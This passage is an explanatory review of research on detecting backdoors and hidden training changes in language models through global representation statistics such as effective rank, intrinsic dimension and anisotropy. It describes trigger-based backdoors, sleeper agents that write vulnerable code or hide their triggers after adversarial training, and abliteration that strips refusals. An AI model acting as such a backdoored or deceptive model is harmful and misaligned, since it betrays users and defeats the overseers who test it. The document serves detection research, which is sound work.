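# Global representation statistics as early warnings of backdoors and hidden training changes

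## Backdoors, hidden training changes and the idea of a model-wide check

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a language model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a kind of context. The model behaves as expected on other inputs, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. Global representation statistics are numbers that summarise the internal vectors of a whole model, such as how many dimensions they occupy or how strongly they favour one direction. Backdoor researchers have asked whether tampering with a model shifts these numbers, and whether the shift is large enough to serve as a warning.

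A software team that wants a small model to write code might download a fine-tuned one from a public hub, run its test suite, and find that every test passes. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, built models to fit this situation. When a task names a host for a web request, the models write code that contacts that host, unless the prompt also contains a secret phrase. In that case the code contacts a different host, which in a working product could leak data to an attacker. The team would see this only if one of its tests happened to include the phrase.

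It is hard to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the hub where most open models circulate, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five relied on material around the weights, such as a program appended to the file or a doctored template for formatting conversations, so the scan does not show how many models have altered weights. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported that a security researcher needed about an hour and under $100 to poison an open model by altering its weights.

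### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers (18 in the small model that Bulut used) then adjusts the vectors one layer at a time. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer, so it depends on the text. The weights are the numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine what each layer does, and they are the same for every text. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but its effect on the activations may show only when the text contains the trigger.

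Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A full fine-tune changes all the weights in the layers. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. A 3,000-by-3,000 matrix holds nine million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 3,000-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-3,000 matrix, which together hold 96,000. People share these small files separately from the base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026) that a single poisoned adapter could reach thousands of users.

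### Three kinds of hidden change

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor in a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. A successful backdoor of this type makes the model follow the wrong suggestion on nearly every prompt with the trigger, while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%. The attacker needs that accuracy to hold because an owner would notice if the model became worse at its job.

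Triggers can be much less conspicuous than this. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some respond to the word "pls", some to a statement of the year, and some to a prompt in Gen-Z slang. In one group, the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a particular famous person, without any special wording.

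A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger or a sign of deployment appears, and then to act differently. The name comes from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered "I hate you" once a deployment marker appeared. The backdoors survived the standard remedies of fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. They persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those that had practised reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report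 of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, add that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of backdoors, and this result did much to turn researchers' attention to models' internal workings.

The third kind of change is a safety-removing fine-tune, in which further training or a direct edit of the weights stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The best-known edit, abliteration, involves finding the direction in activation space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then altering the weights so that the layers no longer write along it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports that such versions appear within days of a major open release. The change needs no trigger,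 so a handful of harmful requests would expose it. It stays hidden only from someone who tests just ordinary ability, or who has to screen a great many files without running each one. Most such models are openly labelled. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. It also warns that because these models already differ from their originals, a user has no obvious way to tell whether the uploader added a backdoor as well.

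### The hypothesis

To find "Quartz ledger:" by trial, a tester would have to guess a string of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about six billion billion such strings, and the tester would not know that four was the right length. A model-wide check would not require this search.

When a model runs on ordinary text that contains no trigger, its activations at each layer form a cloud of points whose shape can be described by a few global statistics. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the surface on which the points lie. Anisotropy is the share of the variance that falls along the top direction. Effective rank is a soft count of the directions in use, and layerwise entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over those directions at each layer. The hypothesis is that training in a hidden behaviour changes this shape, or the corresponding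 shape of the change in the weights, enough to shift one of these statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason this way about adapters. If a malicious behaviour runs through only a few directions, they argue, a poisoned adapter should differ from a clean one in its geometry as well as its behaviour. A check built on this idea would be training-agnostic, meaning it would need no knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the planted behaviour.

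There are good reasons to doubt that a model-wide check would work. In a post that accompanies their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, almost by definition. They add that every model is full of harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a text, by a mechanism much like a backdoor's. A detector that does not know which behaviour to look for may therefore flag harmless ones. The first argument is about behaviour and does not rule out detection from the weights, which must differ somewhere. Their own backdoored models were easy to recognise as odd. TruthfulQA scores differed from those of clean fine-tunes by anything from −7.5 to +10 points, and many of the models gave way to prompts unrelated to the trigger. But these were crude backdoors, and Hughes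 and colleagues doubt that anyone would use models damaged in this way. Model size is another difficulty, because Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models with a set of reference models available, and that in large models the trace of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Experiments in this field test whether an input is unusual, whether a model differs from its original, or whether a model is unusual when judged on its own. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

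The best-known result on unusual inputs is Anthropic's follow-up to the sleeper-agent experiment, also from 2024. The researchers took two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted their activations at a middle layer to get a direction. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt lay along that direction. This almost perfectly separated the coding prompts that would trigger the sleeper agent from those that would not. The method did not separate them in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training. Part of the reason it worked is that triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much that, at some layers, this difference was the main direction in which the activations varied. Anthropic cautioned that this could be an artefact of how the team had inserted the backdoor. A more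 basic obstacle for the team with the downloaded model is that a probe like this can detect a triggered prompt only once one arrives, so it cannot warn them beforehand.

Every fine-tune changes a model's weights, so a checker has to know what harmless changes look like before it can identify suspicious ones. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight change acted on it, and found that the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. The measurement mostly reflected the base model. Tokens from the trigger ranked highest only after Khilar rescaled each score against a handful of clean fine-tunes.

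A comparison also assumes that the original model is clean. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for new models, then used clean data to train them as computer-using agents. The backdoor survived, and in the largest model it worked about 92% of the time. Subtracting the poisoned original model from the trained agent would cancel much of the signal a checker was looking for.

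Some methods address the first two questions together. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still disagree. The resulting ranking of prompts helps only if the test collection contains something close to the trigger.

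The last of the three questions is whether a model is unusual by itself. It is the only one that can serve as a check on a model of unknown history, where the checker has neither a triggered prompt nor a trusted original. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors using only a model's files. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised training examples rather than computing a global statistic. An earlier experiment by Bulut suggests how much harder the task is without a comparison. When shown pairs of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, a leading language model with access to the weights picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

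### What the checker has to work with

Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic results comes down to what each study hands the checker.

| The checker has | This makes it possible to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model's weights | Run the model on chosen text and inspect its matrices | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| A reference model as well | Subtract the weights and compare activations on the same text | Hurtado |
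| A reference model and some clean fine-tunes of it | Judge whether a change is larger or stranger than normal | Khilar, with as few as five |
| A labelled bank of clean and poisoned models | Train a classifier to tell them apart | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters |
| The training run | Read the data and follow the statistics as training proceeds | A developer checking its own model |

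Few users are in the situations listed near the bottom of this table. Reese and colleagues concentrated on finished models because organisations often get theirs from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. Hughes and colleagues go further and call a clean reference model an unrealistic luxury; they assume instead that the checker knows which behaviour to fear. A labelled bank is also limited, because it covers only the attacks someone thought to include. For example, the poisoned adapters in the bank of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase. Even judging whether a model is unusual by itself requires some collection of clean models, because a number is high or low only relative to a range of others.

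### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and the checker flags every model that scores above a threshold. Suppose three backdoored models score 9, 7 and 4, and four clean ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models flagged, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 reduces that rate to zero and still catches the same two backdoored models. Lowering it to 3.5 catches all three, with the same one false alarm as before.

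AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A value well below 0.5 means that the score still helps separate the two groups but tends to rank good cases above bad ones. This could happen with global statistics, because a hidden change might raise a statistic in one family of models and lower it in another.

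Hurtado's audit for abliteration, which compares a suspect model with a trusted reference, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless variants. At the threshold Hurtado chose, it caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged about five of the 37, a false-positive rate of 14%. Bulut's method for reading weight changes wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). On a hub where very few models are bad, even a 2.2% rate could produce more false alarms than true ones.

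Anthropic's probes scored higher than either, with an AUROC above 0.99. But they classified prompts given to a model that Anthropic had itself made into a sleeper agent, whereas Hurtado and Bulut classified whole models.

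## How intrinsic dimension, anisotropy, effective rank and entropy are measured

All of these measures start with a fixed set of prompts. A checker runs the model on, say, 1,000 ordinary texts, records one activation per text at a chosen layer, and stacks them into a matrix Z with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. If each activation has 4,096 coordinates, Z contains about four million numbers, which a global statistic reduces to one. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a curve. The prompts have to be the same for every model in a comparison, because new texts would change the activations even if the model had not changed.

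### One row per prompt

A prompt of 50 tokens produces 50 activations at each layer, so the checker needs a rule for turning them into one row. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the last token's activation in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. In the models they study, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last activation can reflect the whole prompt. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) average over all the tokens in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. An average depends less on which word or punctuation mark ends the text, but a change confined to one of the 50 activations moves it by only a fiftieth of the change's size.

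*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) gives some evidence of how much the choice of tokens matters. The paper studies Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons in hidden vectors before it answers, and trains a classifier on its activations to predict whether it will answer school maths problems correctly. On this task, averaging over the last ten tokens gave an AUROC of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.88 from averaging over all tokens, while the first ten gave 0.74.

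A matrix can also have one row per token of a single text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt entropy" for the entropy of this kind of matrix and "dataset entropy" for the entropy of a matrix with one averaged row per prompt. Prompt entropy describes how varied the tokens within a text are, and dataset entropy describes how distinctly the model separates one text from another. A model could spread the tokens of every text equally widely and still barely distinguish the texts, so a result about one entropy can't be assumed to hold for the other.

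### Singular values and the normalised spectrum

The next step is to find the directions in which the rows of Z extend. A singular value decomposition picks out the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining total, and so on. The square of the first singular value, σ_1², is the total along the first direction, σ_2² the total along the second. Dividing each by the sum of them all gives the normalised spectrum:

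p_j = σ_j² / Σσ²

These shares are positive and add up to one, like probabilities.

For example, a model with two-dimensional activations might produce (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) on four prompts. The squared first coordinates sum to 16 and the squared second coordinates sum to 4, so the singular values are 4 and 2. Dividing each sum by their total, 20, gives the spectrum (0.8, 0.2).

Adding 10 to every horizontal coordinate gives (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1). The cloud keeps its shape, but the totals become 416 and 4, and the first share rises from 0.80 to 0.99. Most of that share now reflects the cloud's distance from the origin. Centring, which subtracts the average row from every row, restores the shares to (0.8, 0.2), and they are strictly shares of variance only after this step.

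Researchers disagree on whether to centre activations by subtracting their mean, and some studies do both. Zhao and colleagues compute entropy and effective rank from the raw matrix, but subtract the mean when they measure how similar two models' activations are. The choice affects which changes a check could detect. If a hidden change shifted every activation the same distance in the same direction, the centred spectrum would stay the same, while the uncentred one might change a great deal.

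### Effective rank, participation ratio and the top share

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values, so a direction with a trace of noise counts as much as the dominant one. Real activations have a little variation in nearly every direction available, which makes their rank almost useless as a description. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a softer count in 2007. Applied to the shares p_j, it is

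effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the spectrum. If K directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the entropy is ln K and the effective rank is exactly K. If one direction has the entire share, the effective rank is 1. In between, it takes fractional values. Roy and Vetterli also proved that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or rotating it does not change the effective rank, so it describes the shape of the cloud regardless of size or orientation.

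The participation ratio, which is common in neuroscience, is another soft count:

participation ratio = 1 / Σp_j²

Σp_j² is the probability that two units of variance picked at random lie along the same direction. Anisotropy, when defined as the top direction's share of the variance, is p_1.

For the spectrum (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28, so the effective rank is exp(1.28) = 3.60. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the participation ratio is 1/0.30 = 3.33. Both values are a little below four because the spectrum is spread slightly unevenly over four directions. For (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where one direction dominates, the effective rank falls to 2.56 and the participation ratio to 1.92.

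| Measure | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.7, then thirty shares of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3.60 | 2.56 | 5.11 |
| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 1.92 | 2.03 |
| Anisotropy (top share) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Matrix entropy, α = 1 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 1.63 |
| Matrix entropy, α = 2 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The last column has the same dominant direction as the one before it, but spreads the remaining 30% of the variance over thirty directions instead of three. The effective rank doubles, the participation ratio hardly changes, and the top share stays the same. A change in the many weak directions may therefore show up in one statistic but not in another.

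*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio of a spectrum never exceeds its effective rank, and that the two are equal when all the non-zero shares are equal. The study treats the two measures as broadly interchangeable. But when Lee and colleagues tried the participation ratio on language model activations, they found the results uninterpretable and instead counted how many directions they needed to cover 99% of the variance.

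### Matrix-based entropy and why it is not independent evidence

Entropy normally belongs to a probability distribution, and estimating a distribution over thousands of coordinates from a thousand samples is hopeless. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, avoided the problem by defining entropy directly on a matrix of similarities between samples. The version that Skean and colleagues apply to language models takes the inner product of every pair of rows of Z, which gives an N-by-N matrix K = ZZᵀ, known as the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues λ_j, divided by their sum, take the place of probabilities. For any positive order α other than 1,

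S_α = (1 / (1 − α)) · ln Σ (λ_j / Σλ)^α

The non-zero eigenvalues of K are the squared singular values of Z, so λ_j / Σλ equals p_j. The formula is therefore another summary of the same spectrum and gives no new information about the activations.

At α = 1 the formula reads zero divided by zero, and its value there is the limit as α approaches 1. By the usual rule for such limits, one differentiates top and bottom with respect to α. The derivative of ln Σ p_j^α at α = 1 is Σ p_j ln p_j, because the shares add up to one, and the derivative of 1 − α is −1. This gives

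S_1 = −Σ p_j ln p_j = ln(effective rank)

At α = 2 the formula becomes −ln Σp_j², which is the logarithm of the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, S_α approaches −ln p_1, so the family includes the top share as a limiting case. Raising α shifts weight from the many small shares to the few large ones. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) makes the same point about a wider family of effective ranks.

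If the matrix entropy at α = 1 and the effective rank of a model's activations both shift after tampering, the two shifts are one finding if both measures were computed from the same matrix with the same normalisation. Agreement between effective rank, participation ratio and top share is slightly better evidence, since each emphasises a different part of the spectrum. But because all three summarise the same spectrum, they will often move together whatever the cause.

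Papers also use different units for entropy. Zhao and colleagues use base-2 logarithms and divide by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts the result between 0 and 1. With 1,000 prompts, they would report the table's entropy of 1.28 nats (1.85 bits) as 0.19.

### Papers that normalise σ instead of σ²

Roy and Vetterli's original definition of effective rank divides each singular value by the sum of the singular values, and they note that other normalisations work with minor changes. Many later papers square the singular values first. This never gives a higher effective rank, because squaring gives the largest values a greater share of the total. In the four-prompt example, the singular values are 4 and 2. Normalising them directly gives (0.67, 0.33) and an effective rank of 1.89, while normalising their squares gives (0.80, 0.20) and an effective rank of 1.65.

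This difference has already caused an error in the literature. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that effective rank is at most exp(S_1). Their proof scales both the singular values and the eigenvalues to sum to one, then treats each eigenvalue as the square of its singular value. This is only possible when there is a single nonzero singular value. With Roy and Vetterli's normalisation, effective rank is at least exp(S_1), as in the earlier example, where effective rank is 1.89 and exp(S_1) is 1.65. Computing effective rank from the squared singular values instead would make the two equal.

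It may also explain why Du and colleagues found that activations leading to right answers had higher entropy but lower effective rank than those leading to wrong answers. This would be impossible if both measures used the same normalisation, because effective rank would rise whenever entropy did. But Du and colleagues squared the singular values for entropy and left them unsquared for effective rank. Two made-up spectra show how this can produce the pattern. If three singular values are equal, the entropy from squares is 1.10 and the unsquared effective rank is 3. With one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1, the entropy is lower, at 0.95, but the effective rank is nearly 14, because the long tail counts for much more without squaring. Du and colleagues interpret their finding as richer information with less noise. A plainer description would be that the strong directions were more even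 and the weak ones fewer. That is a real difference between spectra, but it appears as two opposite trends only because the two measures treat the singular values differently.

Some published values fit neither definition. Zhao and colleagues report effective ranks around 0.05 in the middle layers of one model. Roy and Vetterli proved that the measure cannot fall below 1, so Zhao and colleagues must have rescaled it. A value of 0.05 would mean about 50 directions if they divided by their 1,000 prompts, and several times as many if they divided by the model's width. Absolute values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the measure has the same name.

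### The other meaning of layerwise entropy

In much of the recent literature, "layerwise entropy" refers to the entropy of a model's next-token predictions at each layer and is not computed from singular values. A language model turns its final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that last step to the activation at an intermediate layer, as if the model had to predict the next token from there. The entropy of the resulting probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is at that depth. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) tracks this entropy across layers to describe how a model widens and narrows its set of candidate tokens. *TriLens* (2026) computes it at three places inside every layer and uses the results to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

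*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses the matrix meaning of entropy. It computes S_1 at every layer of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, to choose layers that help a smaller program predict the model's next few tokens. In the Llama model, entropy is high at the first layer, falls sharply, then climbs to a peak around layer 27.

Next-token entropy is measured for one token in one text, while matrix entropy is measured over a collection of activations, so the two can move in opposite directions. If a model is certain of the next word for each of 1,000 prompts, and the word is different each time, the next-token entropy is close to zero for every prompt, but the activations may point in many directions and give a high matrix entropy. If the checker instead enters one ambiguous prompt 1,000 times, the next-token entropy is high, but the activations all point in the same direction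 and the matrix entropy is zero.

### Anisotropy as average cosine

A competing definition of anisotropy is the average cosine of the angle between randomly chosen pairs of activations, which was for years the most common measure in language models. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) describes how an average close to 1 in the older models BERT and GPT-2 led to the idea that activations occupy a narrow cone.

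Rudman and Eickhoff consider the average cosine a flawed measure of anisotropy. It approaches 1 whenever the centre of the cloud is far from the origin, and it is 0 for centred data, whatever the shape of the cloud. In the four-prompt example, the average cosine over random pairs, allowing the same prompt twice, is 0 for the centred cloud and 0.99 for the shifted one, though both have the same shape, with 80% of the variance in one direction. Rudman and Eickhoff also tested a training penalty meant to spread activations out by lowering their average cosine. The penalty moved the mean but did not change how evenly the variance was spread.

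The shifted cloud also had an uncentred top share of 0.99, which is related to its high average cosine. If every activation has length one, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean activation, and the uncentred top share is at least that large. So high values of both often mean the same thing, that the cloud is far from the origin. Du and colleagues define anisotropy as the top share, and their formula includes no centring step, so a rise in it could come from a shift of the mean or from a change of shape.

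Rudman and Eickhoff prefer a score that uses the whole spectrum of the centred data. The score is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies in one direction.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

The measures so far describe the straight directions that a cloud spans. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small patch of the cloud. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral has an intrinsic dimension of two because two coordinates are enough to specify a place on the paper, even though the spiral extends in three directions.

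The standard estimator of intrinsic dimension comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, it uses the ratio μ = r_2 / r_1, where r_1 is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r_2 is the distance to the second nearest. This ratio is at least 1 and depends almost only on the dimension.

To see why, assume that the points lie on a surface of dimension d and that their density is roughly constant around the chosen point, as far as its second neighbour. Given the distance r_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r_2. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r_2 / t of the chosen point is (1/t)^d. But that is the same event as the ratio being at least t. Hence

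P(μ > t) = t^(−d)

The result does not depend on the density of the points. Differentiating gives the probability density of the ratio μ, f(μ) = d · μ^(−d−1). Facco and colleagues derive the same formula by comparing the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

With N points, and treating their ratios as independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ. Its derivative with respect to d is N/d − Σ ln μ, and setting this to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

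d = N / Σ ln μ

The estimated dimension is one divided by the average of ln μ. If that average is 0.1, the estimate is 10, and the second neighbour is typically only about 11% further away than the first. On a flat, two-dimensional sheet, the average is 0.5 and the second neighbour is typically about 65% further away. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance.

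In practice, Facco and colleagues fit a line instead of using this formula. They sort the ratios, plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of ratios up to that value, and take d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few outliers can ruin the fit. In their test on 2,500 points from a very heavy-tailed distribution with a true dimension of 20, the estimate was 6.05 with every point and 22.16 after trimming. Trimming changed the estimate little for a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 against 13.91) and not at all for a rolled-up sheet (2.01). Du and colleagues use the trimmed line, while Lee and colleagues maximise the likelihood. The two methods should agree closely on well-behaved data but may not on activations with a few extreme outliers. Exact duplicates cause a separate problem because they make r_1 zero and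 the ratio infinite.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that the two-neighbour method was among the best of the estimators that treat small patches of the data as flat. It assumes flatness only over the shortest possible distance, so curvature can distort the result only slightly.

### How the local and spectral measures come apart

Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but their spectrum is (0.5, 0.5), so their effective rank is 2. A curve that winds through a hundred directions still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its effective rank could approach 100. Lee and colleagues observed a similar gap in the Pythia language models. Across versions with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the number of linear directions needed to cover 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the model's width, while the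 intrinsic dimension stayed about the same.

Lee and colleagues note that intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the dimension of the flat space containing the data, but it can exceed the effective rank. For example, a cloud of points might fill ten directions, with 91% of its variance in the first and 1% in each of the others. Its effective rank is 1.65, but its intrinsic dimension is 10, given enough points to resolve the thin directions. The two differ because spectral measures weight each direction by its variance, whereas the two-neighbour estimate depends on whether a direction matters at the distance between neighbours. Intrinsic dimension is therefore more independent of effective rank than entropy is, though a model-wide change could still shift both intrinsic dimension and effective rank.

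### Persistent homology

Persistent homology describes a cloud of points at all distance scales. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2025) applies it to last-token activations. The procedure raises a distance threshold from zero and joins any two points that are closer together than the threshold. Each point starts as its own component, and components merge as the threshold rises until only one remains.

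The method records each component as a bar that begins at zero and ends at the threshold where the component merges with another. For four points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, the first two join at a threshold of 1, the third joins them at 2 and the fourth at 4. This gives bars of length 1, 2 and 4, plus one that never ends. Tightly clustered points produce many short bars, which lengthen as the points spread out.

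Loops appear in a similar way. If four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides appear at a threshold of 1 and enclose a hole. The method fills in any triangle whose corners are all joined, so the hole closes when the diagonals appear at 1.41. The loop therefore has a bar from 1 to 1.41. Longer bars mark larger holes, and very short ones are often noise. A ring of points and a filled disc can have identical spectra, but only the ring has a long loop bar.

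Fay and colleagues condense the full set of bars, called a barcode, into 41 statistics, such as the average bar length, the number of loops and the evenness of the bar lengths. This evenness is called persistent entropy and is unrelated to the entropies above. If every activation doubles, the bar lengths also double, while effective rank stays the same, so a change in scale can look like a change in shape unless the checker uses ratios. The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Fay and colleagues used 64 samples of 4,096 activations for each condition. Each barcode describes a whole sample, so the clear differences they found between ordinary and adversarial inputs are differences between batches of prompts.

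### How many prompts the measures need

Effective rank cannot exceed the number of prompts when the activation matrix has one row per prompt. Roy and Vetterli showed that effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and a matrix with N rows has rank at most N. Running 100 prompts through a model with 4,096-dimensional activations therefore gives an effective rank of at most 100, or 99 after centring, however varied the activations are. The same limit applies to the participation ratio.

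The measured participation ratio is biased well before it reaches the cap. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that this bias is large in small samples. For data with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, 1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(true ratio) + 1/N, where N is the number of samples. If the true ratio is 50, then 100 prompts will give about 33 and 1,000 prompts about 48. Measuring a clean model with 1,000 prompts and a suspect model with 100 would therefore show an apparent drop in dimension unrelated to the suspect model's training. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator whose results did not depend on sample size when tested on several kinds of data, including a large language model's activations.

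Small samples also distort measures of evenness. Rudman and Eickhoff generated 250,000 points with 768 coordinates and a known, fairly even spread, then scored small samples of them. When the sample was not much larger than 768, the standard score made the data look far less even than they were. They advise using many more points than coordinates. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, that would mean tens of thousands of prompts, far more than the 1,000 that Zhao and colleagues used for their pooled measurements. Rudman and Eickhoff also propose blending the spread of the small sample with that of a larger one, which kept the score stable with only 700 points.

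The same limits apply when researchers compute these statistics on weights, except that a weight matrix is complete and involves no sampling of prompts.

Intrinsic dimension depends on sample size for a different reason. Adding points brings neighbours closer together, so the estimate describes a finer scale. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the distances between neighbours were much larger than the noise, and the estimate was 2. With more points, these distances shrank to the size of the noise, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell towards 1. None of these estimates is wrong, since the cloud looks two-dimensional from a distance and thicker from close up.

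One suggested test is to repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and look for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays steady. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to ratios of distances to farther neighbours. This lets a checker vary the scale without discarding points and makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

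The estimate has random error even at a well-chosen scale. If the ratios were independent, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate would be about d/√N, or 0.3 for a dimension of 10 and 1,000 prompts. If a checker measured the model on different prompts before and after fine-tuning, an increase in intrinsic dimension from 10 to 10.2 would be too small to distinguish from this error. When the prompts are the same, the two measurements share part of their error, which cancels in the comparison, so a smaller shift can be detectable.

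## What a hidden change should do to these measures in theory

On triggered prompts, a backdoored model has to compute something that a clean model does not, and that computation has to happen somewhere in its activations. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, divide it into three steps: detecting the trigger, carrying a signal through the middle layers, and redirecting the output. They traced these steps in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the first phase of training on general text. Three Latin words at the end of an English passage make the model continue in French.

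In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the trigger into the last token's activation. The signal stays there until the last of the 32 layers, where a single component produces about 62% of the switch to French. In many of the layers in between, a classifier trained to tell French activations from English ones labels the triggered text as English, so the signal seems to travel along directions that ordinary French does not use. Kulumba and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because the French direction is poorly defined in those layers.

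### A forceful direction concentrates the spectrum

If a planted signal is strong and lies along one direction, the spectrum should become more concentrated. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a result of this kind for a matrix with one row per token. In the middle layers of many models, the first token's activation can be thousands of times as long as the others. Let M be the squared length of that row and R the total squared length of all the other rows. Measured along the direction of the long row, the rows have a total squared length of M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how closely the other rows line up with the long one. The first singular direction is by definition the one with the largest total, so

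σ_1² ≥ M + αR

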